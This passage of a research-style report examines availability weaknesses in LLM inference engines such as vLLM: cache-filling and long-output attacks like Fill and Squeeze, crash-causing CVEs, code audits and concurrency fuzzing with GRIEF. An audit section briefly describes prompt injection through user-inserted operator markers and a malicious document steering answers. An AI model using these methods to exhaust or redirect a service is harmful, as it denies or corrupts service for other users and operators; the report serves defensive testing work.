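| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 7.1 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 14.1 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 16.2 | 49.8% |

The token averages cover ten models and the simulation presumably used one, so the exact match in the last row is partly luck. With 1% hostile traffic at the same limit, the implied ratio is about 26, probably because so few hostile requests make the estimate noisy. Still, computing time seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, as the simple formula assumes. If the extra computing time for late tokens had dominated, the ratio in the last row would have been in the hundreds.

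The last column fits less well. If hostile requests take 64.3% of the time on a fully busy machine, the number of ordinary requests served should fall by the same percentage, but Liu and colleagues measured a fall of 49.8%. Random variation between runs may explain part of the gap, since even without hostile traffic the machine served 8.5 requests a minute at the highest limit and 7.9 at the next highest, although a higher limit should not make it faster.

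Two features of the simulation make the attack look worse than it would be on many real services. First, all the ordinary requests were easy questions with short prompts. Requests on Nixon and colleagues' commercial platform were much larger, averaging 5,800 input and 410 output tokens. If an output token costs three times as much as an input token, as is common in price lists, a hostile request costs about eight times as much as that average request.

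The other is that each request occupied all eight GPUs while later requests waited. A three-minute answer then delays everyone behind it by three minutes. Engines with continuous batching instead process several requests at the same time.

Neither point is much comfort to someone who pays by the token. Suppose a shop pays $1.50 per million output tokens and strangers send its chatbot 100,000 questions in a day. Ordinary answers of 1,158 tokens would cost about $174, and answers of 18,759 tokens would cost about $2,800. The chatbot could still answer every question promptly, so the availability chart would show no problem.

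### Why long answers mostly delay themselves

Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack on a server that did use continuous batching. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in vLLM on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and allowed up to 16 requests in the batch. Between 50% and 75% of the requests were hostile and made the model write very long answers. The other users' time to first token was only 3% to 5.7% longer than on a server under no attack.

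A long answer occupies one place in the batch and leaves the others free. If twelve of the sixteen places hold hostile requests that will run for several minutes, the other four still free up quickly, so nobody has to wait for the twelve to finish.

Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound for the average delay. While the server has spare places and spare memory, a hostile request delays another user's first token by at most

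(prefill time of the hostile request) / (number of places in the batch).

If the prefill takes 100 milliseconds and the batch has 16 places, the bound is about 6 milliseconds. The bound does not depend on the length of the hostile answer, so an attacker gains nothing here by making the model write 30,000 tokens instead of 3,000.

Other users saw a slight slowdown after the first token, though it was far from an outage. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, an increase of roughly 7%. This happens because the GPU has to read the cached keys and values of every request in the batch at each decode step, and long answers have large caches.

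### How quickly the cache fills

The bound holds only while there is free memory, and there is less of it than one might expect. For a single token, counted across all the layers of a model, Gordic's formula for the size of a cache block becomes

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token, which is often shorter than a word, therefore takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of memory, or about 147 kilobytes. A request with 32,000 tokens of prompt and answer needs 4.7 gigabytes.

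Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the card's 48 gigabytes, which is about 43. The model's 8.2 billion weights take up 16.4 gigabytes. At most 27 gigabytes remain for the cache, enough for about 180,000 tokens. The card can therefore hold:

- 180 short exchanges of 1,000 tokens each
- 29 requests of the average size on Nixon and colleagues' platform
- five requests of 32,000 tokens each

Ten answers as long as those Liu and colleagues obtained would fill the cache. The cache's size may also explain why the first experiment had such a mild effect. The batch held at most 16 requests, which would have had to average more than 11,000 tokens each to fill the cache.

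### What happens when the cache is full

Two ordinary rules of the scheduler cause trouble once memory runs out. The first is that vLLM, by default, admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue does not fit into the free memory, the engine admits none of the requests behind it, even if the next ten are small enough to fit. Without this rule, small requests could keep overtaking a large one forever.

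Under the second rule, vLLM evicts the newest running request when memory runs out. The evicted request returns to the front of the queue, and the engine later has to reprocess its prompt and all the text generated so far. A few extra tokens from one user can therefore force the engine to recompute tens of thousands of tokens for another. When the evicted request resumes, memory is nearly full again and the cycle may repeat, so the GPU stays busy but spends much of its time redoing earlier work.

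Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze that keeps a server in this condition. They compared it with three earlier attacks that only made answers longer. The table shows the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds.

| Model | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, basic version | Fill and Squeeze combined with an earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
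| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

In the paper's best-known result, the basic version of the attack caused a slowdown of 75 to 742 times compared with no attack, but that range covers only the first two models. On the third, the slowdown was 68 times. For the slowest 1% of ordinary requests to Qwen3-8B, the first token took about 400 seconds or more, compared with about a quarter of a second without an attack. At the paper's assumed token prices, the hostile requests in that run cost 75 cents.

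The paper also reports an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with earlier attacks. That range can mislead because it includes a comparison with an attack that had almost no effect on waiting times in these tests. Compared with the strongest earlier attack on each model, the combined version made users wait about 20 times as long on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and 1.2 times as long on the DeepSeek model. The time per output token was 1.5 to 4 times as long as under earlier attacks. The basic version made it 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as with no attack.

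LoopLLM, the strongest earlier attack on Qwen3-8B, raised the time to first token by only 3% to 5.7% in the first experiment, where the server still had memory to spare. In these tests, it raised the average from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the engine evicted requests 1,104 times. The small increase in the first experiment therefore doesn't show that simple attacks are harmless.

Another open-source engine, SGLang, was in some cases even easier to block. When it admits a request, SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens. This should make evictions rarer, but it also means that SGLang may turn away new requests while part of its memory is still empty. When SGLang served Gemma, LoopLLM delayed the first token by 267 seconds on average, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

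The tests used small models in a laboratory, mostly on one GPU, with default settings and no limits on individual customers. Wang and colleagues did not attack any public service, and large providers generally have some of those limits, so the delays in the table do not predict what would happen to ChatGPT or Claude. The results are more relevant to a company that installs vLLM on its own server and keeps the default settings. A few employees at such a company could fill the cache by accident if they uploaded long reports at the same moment. In one of the Microsoft incidents, the KV cache came under pressure, and the engineers mentioned no attacker.

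### What a tester should measure

A test for this weakness has to measure delays for other users, because a slow answer to a computationally heavy request is normal and proves little. The tester first runs ordinary traffic at a realistic rate, then adds heavy requests in small steps and records the other users' time to first token and time between tokens. The useful result is the point at which either figure misses its service level objective. The test is best run on a separate copy of the service with the same settings, because a test that finds the weakness will also disrupt the service.

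The choice of statistic is especially important here because a few requests can be delayed far more than the rest. When LoopLLM ran against the DeepSeek model in vLLM, 99% of ordinary requests received their first token within about 0.56 seconds. The average was 1.07 seconds, so the slowest 1% must have waited more than 50 seconds on average. An operator who monitored only the 99th percentile would have missed these delays, and one who monitored only the average would have seen what looked like a mild slowdown for everyone.

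The engine's counters, such as queue length, the share of the cache in use and the number of evictions, help explain a delay but cannot replace measurements of how long users wait. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, a weakened version of Fill and Squeeze caused 854 evictions and an average wait of 3.6 seconds, while the full version caused 268 evictions and an average wait of 12.1 seconds.

Testers also need to vary the background traffic. The basic attack multiplied Qwen's time to first token by about 76 when the background traffic was short questions. With longer conversations the factor was 41, but the later tokens slowed down more. In a replay of recorded traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache. Testing only at quiet times would therefore make the service look safer than it is.

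To test for denial of wallet, the tester needs a record of the tokens and GPU time each customer used and how much that customer paid. A large gap between the cost of that usage and the payment is a weakness even if every response arrives on time.

### Which limits help, and whom they hurt

Hostile requests are hard to recognize by their content. Liu and colleagues tried to detect them with a filter on the input and a second check on the first 2,000 tokens of the output. The combination caught every request from two older attacks but only 1.6% of their own hostile requests, and it wrongly flagged 1.1% of the competition problems. Because a request that looks like a hard puzzle may well be legitimate, providers have to rely mainly on limits that apply to everybody, and each of these limits restricts some legitimate customers.

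The simplest defence is a cap on the length of answers. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, lowering the cap from 32,768 to 4,096 tokens cut the share of computing time taken by hostile requests from 64.3% to 27.4%. A cap also limits how much cache one answer can fill. But the AIME problems needed almost 12,000 tokens on average, so a cap of 4,096 would cut off many legitimate solutions before the model reached an answer, and the customer would still have used 4,096 tokens. A provider could set a low cap by default and let customers request a higher one for particular jobs, so that it at least knows in advance which jobs may take a lot of computing time.

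A cap on pending tokens limits how much work one customer can have waiting or running at a time. OWASP recommends restricting queued actions, and Microsoft's engineers did so during their overload. The cap hurts customers who send work in large batches. A law firm that submits 300 contracts on a Friday evening would have most of them rejected, perhaps while the GPUs are nearly idle, and would have to write software that submits them gradually.

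Many services limit requests per minute, which is a poor measure of how much computation an account uses. At 100 requests a minute, an account can use about 116,000 output tokens on SimpleQA questions or 1.9 million on hostile ones. According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers such limits sufficient in its 2026 edition and calls for controls that count tokens, along with spending caps. A quota based on computation is fairer to people who send many small requests, but people with hard problems can't predict how long a model will reason and may run out of quota in the middle of a project.

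A spending cap can also turn an attack on the shop's budget into a denial of service. If strangers run up the chatbot's bill until it reaches the cap, the chatbot stops working for real customers. Following OWASP's advice to let services degrade gracefully, the shop could switch to shorter answers or a cheaper model as spending nears the cap, before turning the chatbot off.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a quota on cache memory. This works only if the quota is below the server's saturation point and the provider applies it to the organization or person behind the requests, not to each account. On the card in the example above, a quota of one quarter of the cache would be about 45,000 tokens. A researcher working with 32,000-token documents could then process only one at a time, even when nobody else was using the server. Four customers using their full quotas could still fill the cache.

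Fair queueing changes the order in which the engine admits requests, for example by alternating between customers. A related method lets small requests skip ahead of a large one that does not fit. According to Wang and colleagues, these methods remove most of the blocking at the front of the queue. If they are applied too strictly, however, people with long documents are left waiting while small requests keep passing them, which the first-come rule prevents. These methods also don't affect requests that are already running, which keep their memory and continue to slow token generation for everyone.

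The strongest protection is isolation, which means giving a customer separate GPUs or at least a separate share of the memory. A hostile request can then harm only the customer whose share it occupies. Isolation loses much of the savings from batching, because one customer's idle capacity can't serve another. Heavy users would presumably pay higher prices as a result, so isolation suits a hospital or a bank better than a free chatbot.

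Extra capacity also helps. Wang and colleagues found that spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and that with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked at the strength they tested. Eight of their cards can share one copy of Qwen3-8B's weights, so by the same arithmetic as before they have room for about 2.2 million tokens of cache, twelve times as much as a single card. That is enough for about 70 simultaneous 32,000-token requests instead of five. An attacker with a larger budget could fill that as well, and when there is no attack the owner would be paying for seven GPUs that ordinary traffic may not need.

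## What do code audits find in the software that runs the models?

People who audit inference engines mostly find familiar programming mistakes. More than half of the flaws publicly reported in vLLM let someone crash, freeze or exhaust the server. Some of these flaws need only one request, which can be very small, whereas filling the KV cache takes several heavy requests.

### How one request stops an engine

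When a customer sends a malformed request, a server should return an error message and keep processing other customers' requests. vLLM has a front end that receives requests and a core process that schedules them and runs the model. The core handles many customers' requests in the same step. If an error occurs there and the program doesn't catch it, the core shuts down and all those customers lose their unfinished answers.

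One example is CVE-2025-62372, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Models that process images first convert each image into embeddings, rows of numbers that represent parts of it. vLLM lets customers send these rows ready-made, but each row must have the length that the model uses internally. If that length is 4,096, an image in 500 parts should arrive as a table of 500 by 4,096 numbers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM checked how many dimensions the input had but not their sizes. A table of 500 by 4,000 also has two dimensions, so it would have passed the check, and the engine would have crashed when it tried to put the rows in place. If a model did not support ready-made embeddings, a later check rejected them with an error that also stopped the whole engine.

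The flaw was present in 33 releases before version 0.11.1 fixed it. Until then, operators could restrict the service to customers they trusted or refuse all images, but refusing images would defeat the purpose of running a vision model.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a similar flaw in models that use the Idefics3 vision component. A specially made one-pixel image caused a mismatch between two tables of numbers, and the resulting error shut down the server. Marketing emails often contain one-pixel images, which senders use to detect when someone opens the message. A company that passed every image in its incoming mail to such a model might have crashed its own server without any attacker.

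GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes another case, in which an ordinary request could cause a crash. Engines can save time through speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. In one version of this feature, a table had the wrong shape after the first step, and any request that used a common setting to discourage repetition then crashed the engine's core. Engineers who tried the feature without that setting would not have seen the problem.

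In all three cases, the engine relied on an unchecked property, a later step failed, and the error stopped a process that all users shared. The obvious repair is to check each request completely when it arrives. It is also useful to catch errors in the core so that only the offending request fails, because this protects against undiscovered flaws. In 2026, an advisory for vLLM still listed three places where an error in a single request could stop the core.

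Running several copies of the engine gives only limited protection against a request that crashes it. If the load balancer resends the failed request to a second copy, that copy crashes too.

These flaws affect only availability, not confidentiality or integrity, and their standard severity scores reflect this. The wrong-shape flaw scores 6.5 out of 10 on one version of the scale and 8.3 on a newer one. For the one-pixel flaw, Exploit Intel lists no known attacks and an estimated 0.02% probability of exploitation. An operator may therefore be more likely to encounter such a flaw by accident than through an attack.

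### A fix that switched the feature off

vLLM can also accept a text prompt as embeddings, and CVE-2025-62164 concerned the way it loaded them. Customers could send the numbers in a sparse format, which lists only the values that are not zero and their positions in the table. If a position lies outside the table, the program may write over memory that belongs to something else. This can crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for its calculations, can check the positions, but it leaves this check off by default to save time, and vLLM did not turn it on.

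The first fix disabled prompt embeddings by default. This protected operators who did not need the feature, but the flaw remained for anyone who switched it back on. In January 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-MCMC-2M55-J8JJ* (2026) called the fix "not sufficient" and described a proper check of the positions. According to *vLLM*, a record in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, versions before 0.13.0 lacked this check.

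A third advisory followed in August. PyTorch's check is a single setting shared by the whole process. vLLM turned it on before loading a set of embeddings and restored the previous setting afterwards. But one request can contain two sets, which vLLM loads at the same time. If the first finishes early, vLLM turns the check off before the second has loaded, so the second goes unchecked. *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 0.26.0 as affected. The code looks correct when read from top to bottom because it turns the check on just before loading, so an auditor has to consider two copies running at once to see the problem.

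Incomplete fixes are fairly common in vLLM's security advisories. At least six of the 37 that GitLab lists for 2026, up to October, involve a fix that left a gap or a protection that covered one route into the engine but missed another. For example, vLLM limited the length of decompressed audio, but only in its transcription service. The chat service used the same decoder without the limit, so a file of a few kilobytes could expand to several gigabytes and exhaust the memory.

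Reading code is a very good way to find this sort of mistake. Once auditors know the decoder is dangerous without a limit, they can search for every place that uses it, including those no test has reached.

### Twenty-five projects, four hours each

In late 2024 and early 2025, the security company Ada Logics carried out the broadest audit of open-source AI software. It worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security reviews, and Alpha-Omega, which paid for the audit. Korczynski and Korczynski of Ada Logics report that the auditors spent four hours reading the code of each of 25 popular projects. They looked mainly for critical vulnerabilities, both traditional and specific to AI.

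The audits found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities. One application used markers to separate users' messages from the operator's instructions but did not remove such markers from what users typed, so a user could write a message that the model would treat as an instruction from the operator. Two projects fetched data from outside sources without checking whether anyone had replaced it.

Another application answered questions about documents that users uploaded. The auditors showed that one malicious document could make it give harmful health advice or leave other documents out of its answers. They could not point to any faulty line of code. They found the problem by thinking about who would use the application and where the documents would come from.

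The vulnerabilities that Korczynski and Korczynski describe change a service's answers but do not stop it from answering. That probably reflects what the auditors were looking for more than how reliably these projects stay up. Only four of the 25 projects were platforms for running or serving models, and vLLM was not among them.

The audit is more informative about the projects' development practices. Nineteen ran no static security analysis, which scans code for known types of mistake without running it, and only one ran it on every change. Sixteen had no security policy explaining how to report a vulnerability privately. Twenty used other people's software with known vulnerabilities, though in a few projects most of that software was in example code. None consistently had two independent maintainers approve each change.

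Twelve of the projects had no published vulnerabilities from the previous two years, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on them. A company that chooses software because it has no published vulnerabilities may therefore end up with software that nobody has checked for them.

Only two of the 25 projects had fuzz tests, and neither ran them continuously. The auditors added fuzzing to one other project, which is written in a language that does not prevent memory errors. The fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. By comparison, about 100 hours of reading code across all 25 projects found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities.

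This comparison makes fuzzing look better than it is, since the people reading the code were looking for particular kinds of flaw and the fuzzer kept running after they had finished. Fuzzing would also have missed the malicious document, because the application did not crash. But developers who care about reliability would want to fix the other 40 or so bugs too, even if no attacker could use them.

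### The audit of vLLM

OSTIF's founder, posting as Derek_OSTIF, later offered vLLM a free review of its own in a post on the project's forum, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. One of the developers welcomed the idea but replied that they most needed people to help fix the issues.

The vLLM project already had a team that handled reports of vulnerabilities. In August 2025, it also began to warn distributors of open-source operating systems about vulnerabilities before making them public, so that the distributors could prepare updates before attackers learned the details (Sidhpurwala, 2025, *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*). At the time, the arrangement did not include companies that run vLLM for their customers.

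X41 D-Sec, a security company, audited vLLM's code. OSTIF managed the work, and Alpha-Omega again paid for it. The audit's best-known discovery, BadHost, was in Starlette, a library that vLLM and much other AI software use to handle web requests. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) explains that Starlette combined the server name given in a request with the path of the requested page, then split the result again. If the name contained certain characters, Starlette split the result in the wrong place, so a login check could examine one path while the server delivered another.

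On affected vLLM servers, outsiders could use the model without the required key, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). This flaw does not cause crashes by itself, but OSV had recommended keys as the first protection against the wrong-shape flaw. On a server with both flaws, an outsider could get past the key and then stop the engine.

An experienced auditor found BadHost by hand. SecWest's *BadHost* stresses that the work began with vLLM and that nobody was auditing Starlette. Four hours would hardly have been enough to trace a request from vLLM into a library that someone else maintains. OSTIF's disclosure covers only BadHost, so it is unclear how many other flaws the auditors found or how many of them affected availability.

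Operators were slow to install the fixed version of Starlette, and OSTIF released further details because it kept finding vulnerable services. Many AI tools include their own copy of the library, so updating the copy on the main system may leave the vulnerable one in use. A separate web server in front of vLLM can block the attack if it rejects malformed server names.

The number of vLLM advisories on GitLab's list rose from one in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 37 in the first ten months or so of 2026. vLLM has gained features and more people are examining it, so the increase does not show that the code is getting worse.

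### Are these weaknesses new, and how many affect availability?

Most of the weaknesses are of familiar types. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. The most common types let attackers run their own code or commands, often because a program trusted data from outside. Language models add a new source of such data, since a model may pass text from a stranger's web page to a program that carries out commands.

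Shifat and colleagues also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with OWASP's categories. Unbounded Consumption applied to 17, and problems in the supply chain of models, data and software applied to 44. About one in five of the 295 advisories had no fix when they collected the data, which supports the vLLM developers' request for help with repairs.

In *LIMA*, Sen, Longoria and Liu studied 60 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama and LocalAI, four programs for running models on one's own machines. Attackers could exploit 25 of them through malicious model files. An attacker uploads such a file to a public site, and the damage occurs when a user loads it, before anyone has typed a prompt. llama.cpp and Ollama both used numbers in the file that described its contents without checking them. In llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, this could corrupt memory and potentially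 give the attacker control. Ollama is written in Go, which prevents that kind of corruption, so the same mistake crashed the program instead.

The share of flaws that affect availability depends on which software the list covers and how one counts.

| Collection | Entries | Flaws that affect availability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM advisories listed by GitLab | 56 | Crashes, hangs and exhausted resources | About 54% |
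| Four local programs, Sen and colleagues | 60 | Resource exhaustion only | 20% |
| The same four programs | 60 | Resource exhaustion and unsafe reading of model files | 50% |
| Sample of LLM-related software, Shifat and colleagues | 100 | Unbounded Consumption | 17% |

The first row comes from sorting the advisories by their descriptions. Its percentage is approximate because GitLab's list is incomplete and contains at least one near-duplicate. The third row includes memory errors that can crash a program, even if the attacker had another aim. Sen and colleagues classified 11 of vLLM's 25 vulnerabilities as resource exhaustion, which is close to the proportion in the first row. For an engine that serves many users over a network, roughly half seems a fair estimate of the share. The share is lower across AI software more broadly, where flaws that let an attacker run code are more prominent.

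Security advisories cover only a small part of all known bugs. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines, including 290 from vLLM, that users had reported by December 2024. More than 35% caused problems other than crashes, such as garbled characters, repeated passages, answers of abnormal length and internal errors that produced no warning. Another 132 were crashes during engine setup, so at most about half of the bugs were crashes that could have interrupted a working service.

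Live services may crash even less often than that suggests. Among the engine failures at Microsoft in 2025, timeouts were far more common than crashes. An auditor who looks only for inputs that crash the engine would miss most of the problems that on-call engineers handle.

### What reading the code can miss

The most obvious limit of an audit is time. vLLM supports dozens of models, several kinds of media and many optional features, and the wrong-shape flaw remained in the code for 33 releases even though thousands of developers follow the project. Even a long audit covers only one version, and the next update can introduce a new flaw.

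A server's exposure also depends on its settings and the models it runs. After the first fix, the prompt-embedding flaw affected only operators who had turned the feature on. The one-pixel flaw affected only those who ran a certain family of models. An auditor who examines the default configuration may correctly find no danger there and still give a false impression of a customer's server, which may be configured differently.

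Some crashes happen because software libraries don't work together. In the 431 crashes that Yu and colleagues collected from people who ran open models themselves, the most frequent cause, at 34.6%, was a missing or incompatible library. Each library may work well with different versions of the others, so to find such a problem, someone has to install the exact combination that the service will use and start it.

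Ordinary tests may not fill these gaps. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of vLLM and Transformers, a widely used library of models, in which the projects' existing tests missed most bugs, often because they did not include the right case. Sen and colleagues turned the patterns behind known vulnerabilities into 33 tests and ran them against recent stable releases of the four programs. In about four minutes, the tests exposed seven new vulnerabilities and 13 published ones that could still be exploited, nine of them in vLLM.

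The tests found no new flaws in vLLM, although researchers reported dozens of other flaws in it in 2026. Tests built from past mistakes are good at finding repeats of them but are unlikely to find other kinds.

Other faults depend on how much work the software is given. The security company Corgea lists a vLLM flaw in which one recording of the maximum permitted length can exhaust the memory and crash the engine. The model compares every part of the recording with every other part and keeps the whole table of results, so doubling the recording's length roughly quadruples the memory the table needs. The code handles short recordings correctly, but whether a long one fits depends on the GPU and on how much memory other customers are using.

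The cache attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments worked without a coding mistake. It exploited two scheduling rules that an auditor could have approved, because they cause long delays only when the cache is full. Faults that depend on the timing of several requests are just as hard to find by reading the code, and the practical way to look for them is to run the engine with many requests at once.

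## What does fuzzing with many simultaneous requests reveal?

Fuzzing with overlapping requests exposes faults that a single request cannot cause. The best-documented example is GRIEF, a fuzzer that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues ran against the inference engines vLLM and SGLang (*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, 2026). In their tests, one request changed another's answer without raising an error, one client deprived eight others of almost all service, and a group of valid requests crashed a server. The cause of the changed answers is still disputed.

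### Why the requests have to overlap

Suppose every request goes through five stages: it arrives, and the engine then processes the prompt, writes the answer, marks the request as finished and frees its memory. One request can go through these stages in only one order, but the stages of two requests can interleave in 252 ways, and those of three in 756,756. Almost all of these orders are harmless, but a fault may appear only if the engine frees one request's memory just as another request claims it. Testers cannot write a test for every order, so they need a program that searches for the dangerous ones.

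An ordinary load test also sends many requests at once, but it mainly measures speed, so a fluent wrong answer passes if it arrives on time. Load tests tend to send a steady stream of similar requests, whereas real customers disconnect halfway through an answer, or send a one-line question just after someone else has submitted a book-length document.

### A timed script as the test input

Most fuzzers alter the contents of one input, such as an image file, but GRIEF alters a trace, which is a timed script of events. For example, client A might send a long prompt at 0 milliseconds, client B might send a short one at 40, and A might disconnect at 55. A trace can also include cancellations and pauses.

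Each request in a trace has two labels. One identifies the request, so that a later event can cancel it. The other identifies its prompt, so that GRIEF can send the same text again at another time or alongside different requests, knowing that a changed answer can't be due to the prompt. The prompts are synthetic, and several can share an opening but end differently, so the testers know which requests should reuse each other's cache blocks.

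GRIEF creates new traces by changing old ones in three ways:

- Timing mutations keep the events but move them earlier or later, which changes which requests share a batch.
- Event mutations add, remove or alter events, for example by inserting a cancellation.
- Splicing joins parts of different traces, with corrected times and new request labels.

GRIEF does some of the splicing deliberately, such as lining up a part of one trace that fills the cache with a part of another that puts the server under heavy load. It can do this because it is a "greybox" fuzzer, meaning it measures some of what happens inside the engine, such as memory use and cache events. It keeps the traces that led to unusual or heavily loaded states and builds the next ones from them.

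### From a suspicious run to a confirmed fault

After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, a sharp rise in the time to first token, corrupted text and cache memory that the engine never frees. If the engine reports what happens to its cache blocks, GRIEF can also check whether two requests wrongly shared a block. None of these signs is enough to report a bug, because a busy server can be slow without having one. GRIEF therefore replays the trace under controlled conditions. An anomaly in the cache blocks counts only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the replays, for example in four out of five.

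Changed answers need a more careful test, because tiny rounding differences between batches can alter the text even though GRIEF has the engine always choose the most probable token. To tell these changes from real faults, GRIEF finds the first token at which the original answer and a clean replay differ, then checks how probable each of the two tokens was in the replay.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Peru?" and the original answer begins with "Certainly", but the replay begins with "Sure". If the replay gives "Sure" a probability of 0.41 and "Certainly" 0.40, a rounding difference could easily reverse their order, so GRIEF dismisses the case. Now suppose the original answer is "The capital is Cusco" and the replay's is "The capital is Lima". If the replay gives "Lima" a probability of 0.97 and "Cusco" 0.0002 at the point where the answers differ, rounding is very unlikely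 to explain this difference, so GRIEF reports a fault.

The rule uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

gap = ln(probability of the replay's token) − ln(probability of the original token).

The gap is about 0.02 in the first case and 8.5 in the second. GRIEF treats a difference as harmless if the gap is below a set threshold and the original token is among the few most probable in the replay. Only the first difference between the two outputs is useful, because after it the model is continuing different texts and the probabilities are no longer comparable.

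This rule can miss real faults. If corrupted memory changes the model's choice between two almost equally likely words, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", GRIEF classifies the change as a rounding effect. Zhao and colleagues accepted these misses so that developers would receive fewer false reports.

### What the campaigns found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours at a time. They mostly used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, because it is small enough to allow many fast tests on one GPU.

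| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes and hangs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities in its text but 13 in its table, and does not explain the difference. The ten confirmed ones are better supported because the engines' developers reproduced the problems and accepted them as bugs, though outsiders have since questioned one, CVE-2026-7141.

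### An answer that changed in company

Zhao and colleagues tested how CVE-2026-7141 could affect customers by giving a larger model, Qwen3-8B, math word problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the fault.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model correctly answered 87 in all ten runs when the problem was sent alone, but left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten runs with the triggering request. The server reported no error, and the wrong answer was as fluent as the right one. In another case, the model worked out the correct answer but kept checking it until the text was cut off. In a third, it gave a wrong total before deriving the right one. Zhao and colleagues do not report what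 share of the problems went wrong.

The first suspected cause was old data in the KV cache. A prompt often doesn't fill its last cache block, and the unused part may still contain another request's data. AjAnubolu (2026), in *[Bugfix] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, proposed clearing the blocks before reuse so that this data could not disrupt the calculation.

That explanation is now in doubt. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, has marked the flaw as disputed since an update in August and says the proposed patch did not fix it. It quotes a third party who attributes the changed answers to harmless rounding differences, which arise because vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed in late October.

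Sharing a batch was not enough to change the answers, which stayed the same alongside an ordinary request. ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, in *[Bugfix][V1] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec*, replayed three of the fuzzer's traces on vLLM 0.19.0. Two reproduced all the expected differences, and in the third, 6 of 15 requests gave inconsistent answers. The replays show that the effect is repeatable, but not what causes it.

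One of Zhao and colleagues' own results fits the rounding explanation better. They replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, and the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. If leftover data from that request were disturbing the calculation, different text should usually have changed the answers in different ways. Rounding depends on the size and arrangement of the batch, not on the text of the triggering request. But some memory faults could also behave this way, for example if the engine read from the wrong place regardless of what was there.

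Rounding is a fairly common cause of such problems, but not the usual one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (*Ekka*, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases in which vLLM or SGLang gave worse or inconsistent answers without reporting an error, and attributed about 19% of them to numerical precision alone.

vLLM has a "batch-invariant" mode designed to give the same result however it groups requests. If the wrong answers disappeared in that mode, rounding would be the likely cause, but neither the paper nor the vulnerability record reports such a test. For a similar vLLM problem, parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, relays a report of up to seven different outputs in 20 runs, which the batch-invariant mode did not fix. Rounding therefore does not seem to explain every fault of this kind.

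The cause matters much more to the operator than to the customer whose total came out as 63. If the problem is rounding, the operator can switch on the batch-invariant mode. If it is leftover data, isolation between customers has been breached. Clearing the blocks reduced throughput by about 2% to 5% in ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org's small benchmark. The contributor had tested the change only with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and had not replayed the traces on a patched engine. The vLLM project had not adopted the change by mid-June 2026.

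### Forty-seven minutes with almost no service

In the slowdown test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM. They completed 3,618 requests in the first phase, with a median time to first token of 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token. When the ninth client stopped, service returned to normal, and the eight clients completed 3,552 requests in the last phase.

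The median wait among those 16 requests was 18.8 seconds, about 1,550 times as long as before. This figure understates the problem because it excludes requests that never received a token. An operator who monitored only the response times of answered requests would have seen a few slow ones and then no data. An alert on the number of completed requests would have revealed the failure much sooner.

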